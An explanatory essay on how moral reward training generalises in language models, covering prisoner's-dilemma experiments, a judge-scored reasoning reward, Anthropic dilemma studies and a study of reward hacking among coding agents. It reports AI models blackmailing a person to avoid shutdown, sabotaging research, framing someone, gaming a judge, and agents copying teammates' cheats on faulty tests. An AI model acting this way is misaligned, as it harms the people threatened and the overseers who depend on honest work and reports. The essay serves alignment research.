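In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Tennant and colleagues trained a small version of Google's Gemma 2 model to play this game repeatedly, mostly against "tit-for-tat", a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. The prompt gave the points table and the previous round's moves, but called the actions "action1" and "action2" and never named the game.

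The duty-based reward punishes betrayal:

R = −3 if the model defects after the other player cooperated, and 0 otherwise.

The outcome-based reward counts everyone's points:

R = the model's points + the other player's points.

For comparison, they trained some models on their own points alone, and others on their own points minus the duty-based penalty.

The duty-based reward depends only on the state and the action, so never defecting against a cooperator is optimal under any dynamics P. The outcome-based reward favours cooperation in every round, because cooperating raises the players' total payoff by 2 whatever the other player does. In training, the duty-trained model almost never defected against a cooperator, and the outcome-trained model learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent.

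The model trained on its own points learned to defect, although a patient selfish player would cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting forever is worth 4 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 13. The training apparently gave little weight to later rounds.

Tennant and colleagues also trained models against each other. Only the opponent's behavior differed, so this is a rare case of fresh training on an unchanged moral reward after a change in P. The duty-trained models behaved much as before, but the outcome-trained ones defected slightly more. The reward probably didn't cause this, because cooperating still adds 2 points to the total in every round. Imperfect training is a better explanation, since it is harder to learn against an opponent that is also learning. Calculating the best policy against a fixed copy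 of the opponent would show which explanation is right.

### The same reward in other games

The researchers then tested the frozen models in four other games, with new names for the actions and an opponent that moved at random. The points are outcomes, and the points table determines which outcomes follow from which moves. A new table therefore changes the dynamics, while the outcome-based reward remains the total number of points. In three of the five games, the totals are:

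| Moves | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Defective coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One defects | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Both defect | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. In defective coordination, cooperating produces an average total of 2q and defecting produces 8(1 − q), so defecting earns the higher outcome-based reward on average whenever q is below 0.8. Against a random opponent (q = 0.5), defecting produces an average of 4 and cooperating produces 1. A utilitarian would want the model to defect here, because the move called "defect" in this game is the one that can help both players most.

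The outcome-trained model cooperated almost every time in all five games. A narrowly learned policy best explains its failure in defective coordination, because the reward there favours defecting, which is the right act by utilitarian standards. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model learned to cooperate regardless of its goal, or that it could not take the opponent's previous move into account. The second suggestion cannot explain this failure, because a random opponent's previous move doesn't help to predict the next one. If a new model trained on the same reward in defective coordination learned to defect, that would confirm the old policy was too narrow.

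The outcome-trained model also had higher regret in two other games than in the prisoner's dilemma, but this is weak evidence against it. The researchers measured regret as the shortfall from the highest possible total in each game. Against a random opponent, a model that always cooperates falls short by 31% on average in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is best, and by 50% in Bach or Stravinsky, where players score only by making the same move. No policy does better on average against such an opponent in either game.

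In Chicken, if the other player always cooperates, the outcome-based reward favours defecting, which gives the model 4 points and the other player 1, instead of 2 each. A utilitarian who counts only the total would accept this, but someone who believes in a duty not to exploit cooperators would say that the reward had become invalid. A frozen model that always cooperates does nothing wrong, so its behaviour doesn't reveal this disagreement.

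The combined reward also needs a larger penalty in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a player who is certain to cooperate gains the model 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Chicken. A penalty of 1.5 would therefore prevent betrayal in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma but not in Chicken, while the penalty of 3 is enough for both.

The duty-trained model almost always followed its rule in all five games. But in defective coordination, the rule can prevent the model from making the move that would help both players. If the designer wanted to prevent betrayal, the reward is wrong for this game, and retraining on it would only teach the model to follow the rule more reliably. Like the delivery robot's flat reward for pushing, the penalty on the act relies on an assumption about the act's consequences.

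### What the models learned about the action names

The models' success with new action names suggests that they had learned more than which word to write. However, when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", each model kept choosing the name that training had rewarded. As a result, the selfish model appeared moral and the morally trained models appeared worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the points table had a similar effect.

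These failures suggest a narrow policy, since renaming an action changes neither its consequences nor its moral value. They also make it harder to tell why the outcome-trained model always cooperated. It may have learned to cooperate, or only to choose the lower-numbered action. The duty-trained model's behaviour is better evidence of a learned rule, because it usually cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection. Training new models with randomly assigned names and table positions would show whether the moral strategies persist without these cues.

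The models' choices were closer to random when the prompt had no points table and described a choice between cleaning with a flatmate and leaving the flatmate to clean alone. The choices still leaned in the direction of the models' training. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games are too similar to show that the models learned a general moral framework.

### Rewarding moral reasoning

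One possible remedy is to reward the reasons a model gives, in the hope that reasons apply more widely than individual moves. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained three larger models in the prisoner's dilemma, with 27, 9 and 8 billion parameters. The reward was

R = game reward + 0.5 × reasoning score.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning. It judged whether the reasoning was sound, fitted a duty-based framework and supported the chosen action, and it penalised attempts to game the score. For comparison, Singh trained other copies with a moral reward for their actions instead.

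The results in ordinary moral situations were mixed. In 30 short stories with four possible actions each, the largest model's average score for unethical choices fell from 0.048 without training to 0.032 with the reasoning reward, on a scale where 0 is best. The 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.050 to 0.067. On 200 yes-or-no questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, the largest model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 66.5%, while the 9-billion-parameter model's rose from 81.0% to 83.5%.

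The largest model also scored 66.5% on ETHICS when trained with the reward for moral actions, but 77.5% when trained on the game reward alone. The drop therefore seems to come from the moral rewards, not from playing the game or from something peculiar to the reasoning score. The model may have applied a rule it learned in one game to questions where the rule doesn't belong.

There is also a serious possibility that the reward was wrong. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements, so the model may have learned to write answers that the judge scores highly. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the scores barely varied between answers. Singh suggests that such training teaches moral language instead of moral behaviour. People could test the judge by scoring a sample of the same answers. If their scores matched the judge's, training on several different games would show whether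 the problem was narrow learning. The stories and questions don't test a change in P alone, because they replace the whole task.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

Anthropic's researchers found a similar contrast between learning particular behaviour and learning the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling company email learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail them. Other dilemmas give the model an incentive to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

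The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. This reduced its rate of misconduct in the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included explicit ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, so the better test scores could have been falsely reassuring.

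A different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, worked better. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best overall in an older version of the audits. The quality of the advice mattered, since the misconduct rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave.

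In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail in particular.

The researchers considered whether Claude's earlier training had accidentally rewarded misconduct, but concluded that it had mostly left gaps. Nearly all the safety training took place in conversations without tools, where the model's output went to a person, whereas in the tests its output could send an email. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness improved behaviour, which would be surprising if those rewards favoured misconduct. Misconduct was also more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't change the effect of an email, so this result again suggests a narrow policy.

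There is also some evidence of a faulty reward. The researchers tried selecting training examples with the preference model, a learned reward that Anthropic used to train Claude on human preferences. This worked even worse than selecting examples in which the assistant resisted temptation. They believe the preference model did not reliably identify good behaviour in these situations. A direct test would be to train a new model on the old preference model's scores in the fictional dilemmas. If the new model learned to blackmail people to earn higher scores, the reward would be invalid in those dilemmas, and more varied examples alone would not fix it.

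Most of these experiments trained models to imitate written examples without a reward, so they are mainly evidence about how policies generalise. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but they learned different values depending on which documents about desired behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The same examples fit several sets of values, just as an expert's behaviour fits several rewards.

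Training on specific failures can still generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced misconduct on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. The agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged solutions that fitted only one. Repeating the work with a single benchmark would test this explanation.

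Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic overall. Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of Anthropic's models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general assessment fits the narrow-policy explanation, but it does not experimentally separate policies from rewards. Lindsey also warns that a model's written reasoning may become a less complete guide to its thinking. Researchers may therefore need to examine internal activity to learn whether a model in a new setting fails to recognise an act as wrong, or recognises this and acts anyway.

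### When only the other agents change

A model's behaviour can also change sharply without any new training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written to trick the tests and told agents to stop and report any problem they could not solve as specified. Agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents broke it, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work. The setup resembles the "partner-swap" test that Ghasemi and Crowley proposed for stable dispositions, and most of the models failed it.

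The record is part of the agent's state and also evidence about P, because it shows how the automated checker responds to cheating. Suppose an agent gains 1 if its cheat is accepted, loses 3 if it is rejected and gets 0 for reporting the faulty test. If the chance of acceptance is a, the expected reward for cheating is a − 3(1 − a), which is higher than the reward for reporting when a exceeds 75%. Seeing an accepted cheat could raise the agent's estimate of a above 75% without changing what the agent values.

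This would explain why copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. But it can't fully explain another experiment, in which an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat should make cheating look less profitable, so these agents may have copied it because it showed them how to pass the faulty test. Vaid considers both explanations, that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that any cheat supplies a method.

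The changed situation best explains the jump from 7% to 94%, since the model's weights stayed the same. Later behaviour supports this. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the rates were 39% and 32%.

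But the situation alone does not determine the behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but did not train any models, so we cannot tell from the experiments whether the other models' original rewards had encouraged cheating. An experimenter could test this by training copies of one model on two rewards, one for passing the visible tests and the other for passing hidden tests without breaking the rule. For each reward, one copy would train alone and another in a team with accepted cheats in the record. If the hidden-test reward prevented cheating only after team training, the policy learned alone was too narrow. If the visible-test reward produced cheating even after team training, the reward itself was flawed.
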